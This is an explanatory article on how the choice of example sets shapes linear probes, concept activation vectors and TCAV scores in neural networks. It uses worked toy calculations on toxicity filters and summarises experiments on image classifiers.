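# How the choice of concept examples shapes what probes and concept activation vectors find

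## Concept examples, probes and activation vectors

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a comment, into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers. Interpretability researchers try to find out what those numbers represent. Some start with concepts people already have, such as stripes, sentiment, toxicity or deception, and look for signs of them inside the network. Their standard tools are the linear probe and the concept activation vector (CAV). Both depend on example inputs, some that show the concept and some that do not. Researchers have to choose these examples, and their choice can change what they conclude about the network.

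Suppose a website filters comments with a network that scores them for toxicity, and someone asks whether the filter relies on profanity. The network has no component labeled "profanity", and its training labels may have covered only "toxic" and "not toxic". The questioner can still run comments with and without swearing through the network and compare its internal activations. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced concept activation vectors (CAVs), which define a concept by a set of examples. For "curly", they suggested a set of hairstyles and texture images. The examples need not come from the network's training data, so an analyst can test a concept that the network's developers never thought of. Because the calculation uses only the particular comments chosen, and not the word "profanity", the result concerns whatever distinguishes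 the comments with swearing from those without it.

### From examples to a direction

The numbers a network computes at a given layer for a given input are its activations. A layer's m activations form a vector, or a point in m-dimensional space. A linear probe is a linear classifier that sorts inputs by their activations. The example set defines the concept for the probe. It consists of positive examples, which show the concept, negative examples, which provide the contrast, and any prompts or formatting around them. Some papers call it the "probe dataset" or "concept set". Getting from an example set to a concept activation vector (CAV) takes four steps.

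1. Gather the positive and negative examples.
2. Run each one through the network and record the activations at one chosen layer. The network's own weights stay fixed.
3. Fit a linear classifier to the two groups. It looks for a vector v and a constant b such that v · a + b is above zero when a is the activation vector of a positive example and below zero when a belongs to a negative one. (The dot means: multiply the vectors entry by entry and add up the products.) The points where the sum equals zero form a flat boundary between the groups.
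4. Take the vector v, which stands perpendicular to that boundary and points to the positive side. This is the CAV.

The groups usually overlap somewhat. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, put the typical accuracy of these classifiers at 80 to 95%. Language models compute activations for every token (a word or piece of a word), so researchers must also choose which activations to use. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, used the activations at the last token of each text, which separated their examples better than taking the maximum over all tokens.

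There is also a shortcut that skips the classifier. Average the activations of the positives, average those of the negatives, and subtract:

Δμ = (mean of positives) − (mean of negatives)

This difference of means also serves as a CAV, but it can point in a different direction from the classifier's vector, even with identical examples, because it ignores how widely the examples within each group scatter. Sadeghi and Becker compare it with the Fisher discriminant, a classifier direction with the closed form Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Δμ is the difference of means and Σ is the covariance within the groups, a table of how the activations vary among examples with the same label. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which examples of the same group differ a lot. If comments with and without swearing both range from three words to three hundred, and the swearing ones happen to be slightly shorter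 on average, the difference of means includes the length gap while the discriminant discounts it. But if every swearing comment is short and every clean one long, the adjustment does harm, because length then separates the groups very well and the discriminant will favour it.

The number of examples also affects the CAV. *Probing the Probes* (2025) trained both kinds of CAV on sets of 10 to 1,000 images and generated pictures that strongly activate each one. With few training images, the two kinds of CAV produced similar pictures. With more, the classifier's CAV for "dog" shifted towards distinctive details such as eyes and snouts, while the difference-of-means CAV hardly changed.

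Papers on this topic often use two measures, AUROC and cosine similarity. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a probe separates positives from negatives. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree. It is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, and runs from 1 for the same direction through 0 for perpendicular directions to −1 for opposite ones. Two probes can both have a high AUROC even if their cosine similarity is low. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, in *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022), found that CAVs for the same concept from two image collections were not very similar, although each predicted the concept well.

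### From a direction to a TCAV score

A CAV on its own only sorts inputs. To find out whether the output depends on it, Kim and colleagues added a second stage, Testing with CAVs (TCAV). Let f(x) be the activations for input x, and h the function by which the remaining layers turn activations into the score for a class, such as "toxic". The gradient ∇h lists how fast that score rises as each activation rises. The conceptual sensitivity of input x is then

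S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

S(x) is positive if the class score would rise when the activations move slightly along the CAV. The TCAV score is the share of a class's inputs for which S(x) is positive. A TCAV score near 1 means that a small move along the CAV raises the class score for almost all of these inputs, and one near 0 means that it does so for hardly any. A TCAV score around 0.5 means that the move has no consistent effect.

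A calculation with invented numbers shows the procedure. Take a layer with only two activations. Two comments with swearing give (4, 5) and (6, 3), with mean (5, 4). Two random comments give (0, 1) and (2, 1), with mean (1, 1). The difference is (4, 3), and dividing by its length of 5 gives the CAV (0.8, 0.6). Let the rest of the filter compute the toxicity score as a₁ − a₂²/2, so that the gradient is (1, −a₂). Now suppose the researcher replaces the random negatives with angry comments that contain no swearing, whose activations are (1, 0) and (3, 0). Their mean is (2, 0), the difference becomes (3, 4), and the CAV becomes (0.6, 0.8). Here are the sensitivities of four toxic comments under each CAV:

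| Activations | Gradient | S with random negatives | S with angry negatives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (5, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| (4, 1) | (1, −1) | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| (6, 1) | (1, −1) | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| (3, 2) | (1, −2) | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| **TCAV score** | | **0.75** | **0.25** |

Both columns use the same filter and the same swearing comments. Each CAV separates its own examples perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, and the cosine similarity between the two CAVs is 0.96. But an analyst would conclude from one column that profanity pushes comments towards "toxic" and from the other that it mostly pushes them away. The example is contrived, because two of the comments have sensitivities so close to zero that a small turn of the CAV flips the sign. Still, the score does have this weakness. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) point out in *α-TCAV* that it counts signs and ignores sizes, so −0.2 counts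 as much as −1.0.

The toy filter includes a squared term so that its gradient varies between inputs. Nicolson and colleagues note that if nothing non-linear follows the chosen layer, the gradient is the same for every input, so the TCAV score of a single CAV can only be 0 or 1. They leave such layers out.

### Detecting a concept and testing whether the network uses it

Schnoor and colleagues distinguish whether a network encodes a concept from whether it uses the concept for its prediction. The accuracy of the CAV's classifier bears on the first question, and the sensitivities bear on the second. Researchers have often treated evidence of encoding as evidence of use, and Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, explains why this is a mistake. The probe is trained on the network's activations after the network has learned its task, so a successful probe shows that the activations contain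 certain information, but the later layers may never use it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), ran controlled synthetic tests in which the task did not require a certain property, and probes still recovered it with high accuracy. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, conclude that researchers should use probing only to generate hypotheses, which they then have to confirm by intervening on the network or by other means.

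Work on steering, which means adding a direction to the activations to change the output, supports this caution. Sadeghi and Becker tested a range of directions between a discriminant and the difference of means in three language models, for truthfulness and sentiment. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the directions that steered best were at least as close to the difference of means as the directions that detected the concept best. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports that restricting probes to directions with a strong effect on the output lowered median accuracy only from 93.8% to 90.4% and substantially improved steering. So ordinary probes seem to rely partly on variation that helps them tell the examples apart but that the network hardly uses.

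TCAV does better than a probe alone on this point, because the gradient comes from the network's own computation. Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on networks whose reliance on a concept could be measured separately. They trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each image, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then measured how much each network relied on the picture by testing it on images without captions. TCAV scores closely matched these results for cabs and cucumbers. Fifty people shown saliency maps, which highlight influential pixels, identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

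This is good evidence for the gradient step but weaker evidence for TCAV as people use it, because it is hard to choose the wrong examples of captions and pictures. In a harder case, Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on synthetic images in which only triangles could be red, and the CAV for "red" overlapped with the one for "triangle". "Red" then received a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although colour is not part of the class's definition and the network made no mistakes on the 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles. The score measured sensitivity to the direction the researchers had labelled "red", which was not specific to colour.

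### What goes into an example set

The first step is to choose the positive examples, and there is rarely only one candidate set. Pfau, Young and colleagues note in *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) that either colour patches or coloured objects could define a colour. For profanity, one could collect slurs, mild oaths, or swear words with asterisks in them. The resulting direction can reflect anything the chosen examples share. Kim and colleagues, for example, built a CAV from pictures of CEOs and sorted images of stripes by their similarity to it. The top three were pinstripes, which the researchers connect with the suits and ties that a CEO may wear.

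The negative examples matter as much as the positive ones, because a CAV describes a contrast between them. Researchers usually use random inputs as negatives, but may also use inputs that show an opposite or related concept. Kim and colleagues call the result a relative CAV, for instance when it contrasts stripes with dots and meshes. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) describes a variant that averages only the positives, so that the choice of random negatives has less influence. The resulting vector still describes a contrast, but with the zero point of the activation space.

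A confound is any feature other than the concept that differs between the positive and negative examples. Topic and length are common confounds in text, and swearing is another if the concept is toxicity. With language models, the wording around an example can also be a confound. Some researchers create negatives and positives by placing paired instructions, such as "be honest" and "be deceptive", before the same text, and a probe may then detect the instruction. Smaller decisions about how to present the examples are also part of the example set. Sadeghi and Becker, for instance, put each true or false answer after its question and left out the chat formatting that these models normally receive.

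Someone also has to write or find the examples and label them. Kim and colleagues took some of their images from a search engine. Nicolson and colleagues studied skin lesions using twelve clinical concepts with expert labels and three more that they labelled by hand themselves. Sadeghi and Becker derived the labels for the concept "unknown" from each model's own answers. Sharkey and colleagues stress that this work can take substantial effort for a single concept, and that a probe can only find concepts that people have defined precisely enough to build data for. They suggest automating how example sets are built.

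Concept examples take effort to collect, which also limits their number. Kim and colleagues used 30 images per concept to show that "arms" mattered for the class "dumbbell". *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) reports that a concept in Broden, a widely used annotated image collection, has about 50 examples on average. Random negatives take almost no effort to collect by comparison.

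### Repeated runs against random sets

Any two groups of inputs yield a CAV, even groups picked at random. To guard against such a "meaningless CAV", Kim and colleagues trained many CAVs for each concept, typically 500, each against a fresh batch of random negatives, and computed a TCAV score for each one. They accepted the concept only if a two-sided t-test, corrected for multiple tests, showed that the mean score differed significantly from 0.5. The test removed "dotted", which had received a high score for zebras at one layer of an image classifier. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" always ranked as the most important concept.

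In later work, Nicolson and colleagues train 30 CAVs per concept and compare their scores with those of CAVs trained to separate two sets of random images, using Welch's t-test with a threshold of p < 0.01. This replaces the assumed baseline of 0.5 with a measured one, which is often very close to 0.5.

The procedure guards against unlucky draws of negatives, which Wenkmann and Garreau warn can produce a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. It also guards against directions that affect the class no more consistently than a random one would. But every run uses the same positives, so the test cannot detect a badly chosen set of them. If all the swearing comments are also short, all 500 CAVs can encode length and still give very similar scores.

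## What theory says about changing the examples

When an analyst collects a second set of swearing comments and fits the CAV again, the new vector will differ from the old one. If the comments come from the same source as before, the difference is sampling noise, which shrinks as the sets grow. If the comments are of another kind, say mild oaths instead of slurs, the target vector changes too. The target is the vector the CAV would converge to with unlimited examples of the chosen kind, so collecting more examples of that kind cannot remove this part of the difference.

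Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, derive a formula for the difference of means that keeps noise and target apart. Let the positives come from a population of activations with mean μ₊ and covariance Σ₊, and the negatives from one with mean μ₋ and covariance Σ₋. With n₊ and n₋ independent examples, the CAV has

average = μ₊ − μ₋

covariance = Σ₊/n₊ + Σ₋/n₋

The average is the target, and the covariance describes the noise around it. Only the covariance depends on the sample sizes, so using a hundred times as many examples reduces the covariance to a hundredth and leaves the average unchanged.

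### How quickly the noise falls

Analysts can rarely enlarge both groups, because positives are scarce and random negatives are cheap. Wenkmann and Garreau analyse this situation. They keep n positives fixed, draw N random negatives from the network's training data, and let N grow without limit. Their classifier is a logistic regression, which models the probability that activations a belong to a positive example as 1/(1 + e^−(α + β · a)). The vector β is the CAV, and a penalty of strength λ keeps it from growing too long. They make four assumptions:

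- The random examples surround the mean of the positives, so that a fixed share of them lies beyond it in every direction.
- The intercept α falls as the negatives pile up, in such a way that e^α shrinks in proportion to 1/N.
- The CAV β_N, fitted with N negatives, approaches some fixed vector β∞.
- Extreme activations are rare enough for certain exponential averages to be finite. Bounded or normally distributed activations meet this condition.

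Under these assumptions, as N grows,

√N (β_N − β∞) → Normal(0, Σ)

The CAVs from different random draws scatter around β∞ in a bell shape, with a covariance of about Σ/N. The theorem assumes that β∞ exists. Wenkmann and Garreau measure variability as the sum of the variances of the CAV's entries, and this sum falls as 1/N under one more technical condition. With ten times as many negatives, the variance is a tenth as large and the typical error is about a third as large. An input's gradient does not change between draws, so the variance of the input's sensitivity also falls as 1/N.

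They tested this on images, tables, text and combined image-text data. The networks included ResNet-50 (an image classifier), a small network that predicts income from census data, a sentiment classifier based on the language model BERT, and CLIP, which matches images with captions. For each N between 10 and 300, they trained 50 CAVs and measured their spread, then repeated the procedure ten times. They conclude that variability falls roughly as 1/N in all four data types and for every fitting method.

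Their fitted curves suggest that how quickly variability falls with N, the number of random images, depends on the method. At one layer of ResNet-50, the variability follows 7.24/N + 0.01 for the difference of means, 7.71/N + 0.10 for logistic regression and 3.01/N + 0.49 for a linear support vector machine (SVM), the default classifier in the original TCAV software. Going from 30 to 300 random images therefore divides the variability by about 7, 3 and 1.2 respectively, whereas the 1/N rule predicts 10. The theorem describes very large N, and 300 is apparently not large enough for the classifiers. The SVM's training procedure is also random, which may explain part of the constant 0.49. For the difference of means, theory gives a variability of exactly 1/N times the total variance of the random activations, at any N.

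### Why TCAV scores can stay noisy

A steadier CAV does not always give a steadier TCAV score. The score depends only on the sign of each sensitivity, and even a tiny error can flip the sign if the sensitivity is close enough to zero. Suppose a comment's sensitivity is 0.05 at the target, and sampling noise gives it a standard deviation of 1/√N, where N is the number of negatives. The sign is then wrong in 31% of draws with 100 negatives, in 16% with 400, and almost never with 10,000. If the sensitivity at the target is exactly zero, the sign is equally likely to be positive or negative at any N.

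Testing more comments does not average these flips away, because every comment in a run is scored with the same CAV, and an unlucky CAV can flip many of them together. Wenkmann and Garreau found that in most settings the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant as the number of random texts, N, grew. For one layer of the sentiment classifier, their fitted curve for the variance is 0.329/N + 0.0226. With 300 random texts, the score therefore still has a standard deviation of about 0.15, which could easily move it across 0.5.

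Averaging over s independent runs does reduce the variance, by a factor of s, so 25 runs would bring the spread down from 0.15 to 0.03. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend using the difference of means with as many negatives as computing resources allow when the goal is a stable direction, for example to steer a network. For a stable TCAV score, they recommend dividing the negatives among many runs of modest size. They name no universal N or s, since the constants depend on the layer, the network and the software settings.

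Schnoor and colleagues, in *α-TCAV*, dispute the advice to divide the negatives. With a fixed supply, more runs mean fewer examples per run and a noisier CAV in each. Wenkmann and Garreau's experiment already includes this extra noise, since they split the same 2,000 random images into more and more groups, and the variance of the average still fell. But noisy CAVs also pull the average towards 0.5. In the invented case above, a class in which every comment has a sensitivity of 0.05 has a score of 1 at the target, yet many runs with 100 negatives each would average about 0.69. Schnoor and colleagues propose training one CAV on all the examples and replacing each yes-or-no vote with a smooth one, Φ(αS), where S is the sensitivity and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A sensitivity near zero then counts as about half a vote. Under a Gaussian model, one choice of α gives the same mean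 as the averaged score, with no larger variance. This choice saves computation but keeps the pull towards 0.5. Another choice turns each vote into the probability that the underlying sensitivity is positive.

### What the vector converges to

The limit β∞ still depends on the n positives that the analyst started with. Wenkmann and Garreau's proof shows how. Give every random example z a weight proportional to e^(β∞ · z), so that examples further along the CAV count for more. The weighted mean of the random examples then equals

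x̄ − (λ/n) β∞

where x̄ is the mean of the positives. Without the penalty it equals x̄ exactly. So the CAV is the vector that tilts the random data until their mean reaches the mean of the positives, or nearly reaches it.

If the random activations are normally distributed with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀, the tilt moves their mean to μ₀ + Σ₀β. Without a penalty, the limit is then Σ₀⁻¹(x̄ − μ₀), which is again the Fisher discriminant, but with the covariance taken from the random examples alone.

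In the limit of infinitely many negatives, the positives affect the fitted classifier only through their mean and, if there is a penalty, their number. *Linear Classifiers Under Infinite Imbalance* (2021) proves this for a broad class of linear classifiers without a penalty. *Asymptotic Inference for Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression* (Goldman and Zhang, 2022) shows that the noise around this limit also depends on the positives only through their mean. When the random data are normally distributed, this noise depends exponentially on how many standard deviations separate that mean from the random data. So positives whose mean is far from the random data may need many more negatives than positives whose mean is close.

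Fifty varied swearing comments and fifty near-copies of a single comment therefore lead to the same CAV if their means are equal. For the same reason, TCAV's repeated runs cannot reveal a confound such as length. If all fifty comments are short, their mean x̄ lies on the "short" side of the random data, so the limiting CAV also points partly toward "short", and adding negatives only brings the CAV closer to that limit. Wenkmann and Garreau also varied the number of positives drawn from a fixed pool and found that larger sets generally made the CAV more stable, but they warn that a larger set can still represent the concept poorly.

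Their companion theorem for the SVM gives no concept direction in the limit, as the number of negatives grows and the number of positives stays fixed. The SVM's loss is an average over all examples, so the positives carry less and less weight, and the limiting formula doesn't include them. Its minimum is at β = 0. This is a reason to keep the groups similar in size when using an SVM.

### An example with hostility and profanity

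An invented example shows how much a change of target can change the result. Suppose a layer has two activations, one for hostility and one for profanity. Profane insults average (2, 3), polite insults (2, 0), friendly swearing (0, 3) and neutral text (0, 0). The gradient of the filter's score is (1, −1) for every comment, so the score rises with hostility and falls with profanity, perhaps because most swearing in the filter's training data was friendly. An analyst wants to know whether hostility raises the score and collects insults to define the concept.

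| Positives | Negatives | CAV (not scaled) | Sensitivity | TCAV score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sweary insults | Neutral text | (2, 3) | −1 | 0 |
| Polite insults | Neutral text | (2, 0) | +2 | 1 |
| Sweary insults | Friendly swearing | (2, 0) | +2 | 1 |
| Sweary insults | Polite insults | (0, 3) | −3 | 0 |

With neutral negatives, the CAVs from sweary and polite insults have a cosine similarity of 0.55. Switching from sweary to polite insults changes the sensitivity from −1 to +2 and the TCAV score from 0 to 1, although both sets consist of real insults and the filter is the same. The sweary insults are usable if the negatives also contain profanity, because subtracting (0, 3) cancels the profanity and restores (2, 0). If the analyst subtracts polite insults instead, the hostility cancels and the CAV represents only profanity.

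Larger samples make the first row of the table more convincing, but they don make it a better answer about hostility. If individual comments scatter around their group's mean with a standard deviation of 2 on each axis, the covariance formula gives the sensitivity a standard deviation of 0.57 around −1 with 50 comments per group, and about 4% of draws produce a score of 1 instead of 0. With 5,000 per group, practically none do. The result would then be extremely stable and pass a significance test, because the sensitivity to (2, 3) really is negative, but it would still be a mistake to call (2, 3) "hostility".

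Negatives picked at random from a website are usually a mixture. If a share p of them is friendly swearing and the rest is neutral, their mean is (0, 3p), the CAV for sweary insults is (2, 3 − 3p) and the sensitivity is 3p − 1. The TCAV score is therefore 0 when p is below one third and 1 when p is above it. When p is exactly one third, the sensitivity at the target is zero for every comment, and the score is equally likely to be 0 or 1 however many comments the analyst collects.

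In practice, papers use different kinds of negative examples. Nicolson and colleagues sample images at random from the same distribution as the network's data. *ConEx* (2026) uses image regions that show other concepts, and *Robust Semantic Interpretability* likewise contrasts each concept with all the others in its collection. Schnoor and colleagues, in *Concept activation vectors*, use pure random noise for some experiments. A relative CAV for stripes cancels much of what textures have in common, but a CAV trained against random photographs can pick up those shared features.

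Schnoor and colleagues call the choice of negatives "rather arbitrary" and warn that CAVs can depend strongly on it. To show the worst case, they manipulated a CAV for a small image classifier by optimising directly in activation space, making the sensitivities of three classes positive or negative as they chose. This does not show that an ordinary choice of negatives would change the sensitivities as much.

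### Many directions separate the same examples

The examples often don't determine a single direction, so the choice depends on the fitting method. If we ignore the scatter, the sweary insults are at (2, 3) and the neutral text is at (0, 0). The vector (2, 3) separates them perfectly, but so do (1, 0), which measures only hostility, and (0, 1), which measures only profanity. The vector (2, −1) also works, since 2 × 2 − 1 × 3 is above zero. With the filter's gradient of (1, −1), the hostility vector has a sensitivity of +1 and the profanity vector has a sensitivity of −1, and the labels give no reason to prefer either vector.

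In real layers, many different CAVs can separate the same examples perfectly. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) tests ResNet-50 layers that have 341,197 activations on average, and trains each CAV on 60 concept images and 60 random ones. A CAV v with offset b separates these images perfectly if v · a + b = 1 for the activation vector a of each concept image and v · a + b = −1 for that of each random image. That gives 120 equations in 341,198 unknowns, so the solutions form a space of 341,078 dimensions unless some examples are redundant or contradictory. Adding to v any vector perpendicular to all 120 activation vectors leaves the scores of all 120 examples unchanged, though it may change the sensitivities and the scores of new inputs. Even randomly chosen groups of images therefore yield a CAV, and perfect accuracy on the training examples is no evidence for a concept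 here.

Walker (2024), in *Concept Boundary Vectors*, shows the same looseness in two and three dimensions. When he rotated a fitted vector away from its optimum, the classification loss stayed low over a considerable angle. He instead proposes pairing positives and negatives along the border between the groups and choosing the vector that best aligns with the differences within the pairs. This objective worsens more sharply as the vector rotates, so it determines the vector more precisely. But if every positive in those pairs contains profanity and no negative does, the vector will still encode profanity.

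Which separator is found depends on the fitting method. A penalty on length favours the shortest vector that fits. Any part of the vector perpendicular to all the examples adds length without improving the fit, so the solution is a weighted sum of the examples. Gradient descent without a penalty also produces a weighted sum of the examples if it starts from zero, because each step adds multiples of them. If it starts from a random vector, the perpendicular part of that vector remains in the CAV. In Wenkmann and Garreau's fits on the census data, which used a penalty, the random start made almost no difference. An SVM selects the separator with the widest gap between the groups.

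These rules often give similar directions. Schnoor and colleagues show in *Concept activation vectors* that ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on squared length, approaches the direction of the difference of means when the penalty is strong and the groups are equal in size. Schmalwasser and colleagues find a similar link for the SVM. With few examples in many dimensions, most examples help determine its boundary, and if the activations also scatter equally in all directions, the SVM gives the same direction as the difference of means.

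Agreement between methods is weak evidence that a CAV has found the right concept, because none of the rules refers to the concept. A penalty on the vector's length favours whichever feature changes the activations most, since a short vector can separate the groups only by using large differences between them. In the example, that feature is profanity, with a difference of 3 compared with 2 for hostility.

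### How many examples are enough

Schmalwasser and colleagues give the most concrete advice, recommending at least 60 examples per concept. Their method, FastCAV, takes the vector from the mean of all examples to the mean of the positives, which has the same direction as the difference between the positive and negative means. On average it ran 46 times as fast as an SVM. When they varied the size of both groups together for three image classifiers, the CAVs' accuracy remained high with more than 60 examples in each group. Using more random sets made the measured accuracy steadier but did not raise it.

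This is a threshold for accuracy, and a stable direction takes more. When they kept the 60 positives and redrew the 60 negatives, SVM CAVs for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only 0.22 to 0.45, depending on the network, at accuracies of 81 to 93%. FastCAV did better, with 0.82 for ResNet-50. A rough calculation shows what it would take to improve on that. In many dimensions, the cosine between two such CAVs is about

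D² / (D² + T/N)

where D is the distance from the mean of the positives to the mean of the random population, and T is the total variance of the random activations. If 60 negatives give 0.82, it takes about 260 to reach 0.95. Even that understates the noise, since every redraw used the same 60 positives.

*Robust Semantic Interpretability* uses 100 to 300 images per concept and recommends including the same number from every class that the network predicts. Otherwise a set for "red" might consist mostly of fire engines, and the CAV would partly represent the vehicle. Balancing the classes changes the direction that the CAV estimates, while adding images in the same proportions only reduces the noise in that estimate. Analysts can balance only the features they have thought of and can label.

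If several candidate sets remain, the paper recommends a statistical criterion for choosing between them. The analyst shuffles the labels within each set many times, computes the resulting concept scores, and keeps the set whose shuffled scores vary least. A low spread makes a real effect easier to distinguish from chance, so the test misses fewer concepts that matter to the network. But the criterion favors a low spread regardless of what the set represents. A uniform set of insults that all contain swearing could easily have a lower spread than a varied set of insults with and without swearing, and the analyst would then choose the set in which hostility is confounded with profanity.

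## Experiments on image classifiers with two example sets for one concept

Theory shows that a new example set can change a CAV's direction, but only experiments can measure how much it changes when an analyst swaps one sensible set for another. The cleanest experiments use photographs. In several large image collections, people have marked every chair, dog and stretch of road, often with an outline. A researcher can keep the trained network, layer and fitting method fixed, define "chair" first with one collection and then with another, and attribute the change in the CAV to the images. The annotators of both collections mean roughly the same thing by "chair", which leaves little room for dispute about the concept.

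### One scene classifier and two image collections

In *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues compared probes trained on two example sets for the same concepts. Their network, a ResNet18 trained on Places365, sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They took concept examples from two parts of the Broden dataset, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images). For each of 32 concepts that appear in more than 1% of the images, they fitted a logistic regression to the activations just before the network's final layer, once with each dataset. They then tested each probe on held-out images from its own dataset.

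The probes worked well, with a mean AUROC of 0.92 for ADE20k and 0.88 for Pascal. But the two CAVs for the same concept were very different, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.087 in the table in *Overlooked factors*. The paper's text gives the mean as 0.078, but the full list of 32 values in the supplement shows that this is the median.

| Concept | AUROC, ADE20k | AUROC, Pascal | Cosine similarity |
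| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ceiling (highest cosine) | 0.966 | 0.930 | 0.267 |
| Person | 0.922 | 0.921 | 0.253 |
| Chair | 0.905 | 0.896 | 0.034 |
| Sofa | 0.959 | 0.912 | −0.009 |
| Rock (lowest cosine) | 0.926 | 0.828 | −0.024 |
| Mean of all 32 | 0.920 | 0.881 | 0.087 |

This layer has 512 activations, and two random directions in 512 dimensions have a cosine between about −0.09 and 0.09 95% of the time. For 18 of the 32 concepts, the cosine falls inside that range. The average is still clearly above zero, so the two collections give directions that are, on average, more similar than random ones.

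The paper compares the CAVs themselves but not their TCAV scores. The results of two other methods also depend on the example images. The paper's best-known example, the hockey arena, comes from a regression that predicts the network's output from the human labels of each image. For the same network, the regression explains "hockey arena" by grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but by plaything and road with Pascal. NetDissect, which labels single neurons with the concept they respond to most, labelled one neuron "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

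Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the two collections differ in distribution, noting that dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. Different base rates don't explain well why the CAVs differ. Chairs have similar base rates in both collections, 13.5% and 16.7%, yet the two "chair" CAVs have a cosine of only 0.034. Base rates should also matter little in theory. If Pascal had fewer dogs but the same kinds of pictures with and without dogs, the mean of each group would stay the same, and a logistic regression would mostly change its intercept.

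A change in what the pictures contain is more likely to change the CAV's direction, and the supplement shows that the two collections differ in this way. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room visible, while ADE20k's show the whole room. The researchers also retrained the network's final layer on each collection to reproduce the network's own scene predictions. The retrained layer matched 75.7% of those predictions on ADE20k but only 63.7% on Pascal, so the two collections probably differ in how closely they resemble the network's training data.

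Some of the disagreement may also be sampling noise. A concept that appears in 1% of the images has about 120 positives in ADE20k's training portion and about 60 in Pascal's. Splitting ADE20k in half and comparing the CAVs from the two halves would show how much noise to expect, but the published cosine similarities all compare CAVs from different datasets.

### Probes trained on false positives

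A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 can still make many mistakes when a concept is rare, because even a small share of the negatives can outnumber the positives. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke trained new probes on such false positives. They used 148 object concepts from Broden and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each concept, such as "horse", they trained an ordinary probe on 50 images with a horse and 50 without. They ran this probe on further images without horses until it had wrongly accepted 50 of them. Then they trained a second probe with these 50 false positives in place of the horse images and with the same negatives as before. They tested both probes on 100 new images with horses and 100 without.

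The second probe was trained without any labelled images of horses. Across the 148 concepts, probes trained this way had a mean accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for ordinary probes. Guessing gives 50%, so the probes trained on false positives achieved 24 of the 31 percentage points that ordinary probes gained over chance. The two CAVs for each concept had a mean cosine of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the CAVs for sink and toilet, which are different but related concepts.

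The accuracy result is strong evidence against treating a probe's accuracy as proof that it has found the concept. The cosine of 0.62 is harder to interpret. The false positives are images that the first probe classified as positive, so a CAV fitted to them will tend to point in a similar direction. Both probes also use the same 50 negative images, so they share the sampling noise in that set. The false positives may also show real parts of the concept. For "car" they contained roads and buildings, which are context, but for "dog" the probe seems to have responded to features of other living animals, and dogs have many of those features too. A CAV for "four-legged animal" is too broad for "dog", but it still captures part of the concept rather than the background.

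The researchers therefore tested how much the probes relied on the background. Using Broden's outlines, they kept the object in each test image and replaced everything around it with a random image that does not contain the concept. They call the accuracy on these altered images "hard accuracy". Accuracy fell from 82.9% to 55.1% for ordinary probes and from 80.4% to 53.5% for difference-of-means probes. They also trained probes to match the outline of the object, which makes the background less useful. The accuracy of these probes started lower, at 63.3%, but fell only to 59.0%.

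So an ordinary probe loses most of its performance on these photographs when the familiar background is gone. Part of the drop may instead come from how unnatural an object looks when pasted onto an unrelated picture. This may shift the activations enough to push many images across the probe's fixed threshold, even if the probe still ranks images with horses above images without them. An AUROC for the same images would show whether this happened.

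The classifiers' accuracy kept improving as the researchers increased each group from 10 to 250 examples, but the difference of means did not improve. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues explain this with a case in which 99 of 100 positive images share a background feature. The one image without it barely changes the average, but training can rotate a classifier's boundary to classify that image correctly. A larger set therefore improves a classifier's CAV most when it adds images without the usual background, such as horses on a beach.

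### Concepts that enter a CAV together

A road behind a car is one case of what Nicolson and colleagues call entanglement. A CAV for one concept is entangled with a second concept if it also separates images that show the second concept from images that don't. They studied this with three versions of a dataset of synthetic images of coloured shapes. In the first, any shape can have any colour. In the second, only triangles can be red; this is the case described earlier, where "red" received a misleading TCAV score. In the third, only triangles can be red and all triangles are red. The cosine between the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" rose from one version to the next. In the third, it was nearly as high as the cosine between two "red" CAVs trained with different random negatives.

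This experiment changes both the network and the examples, because the researchers trained a new network for each version and built the example sets from the shapes that version allows. In the second version, every positive example of "red" consists of four red triangles. The overlap could come from how the network learned to represent red, from the examples, or from both. Running the second example set through the first network would isolate the effect of the examples. By the algebra of confounded examples, "triangle" should enter the CAV in that test too, as long as the network represents shape.

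With real photographs, it is sometimes easier to see why two CAVs are similar. In an ImageNet classifier, the CAVs closest to the one for "sidewalk" were those for bicycle, road and hedge. Hedges have little to do with sidewalks conceptually, but many photographs in the hedge example set show a hedge beside a path or road.

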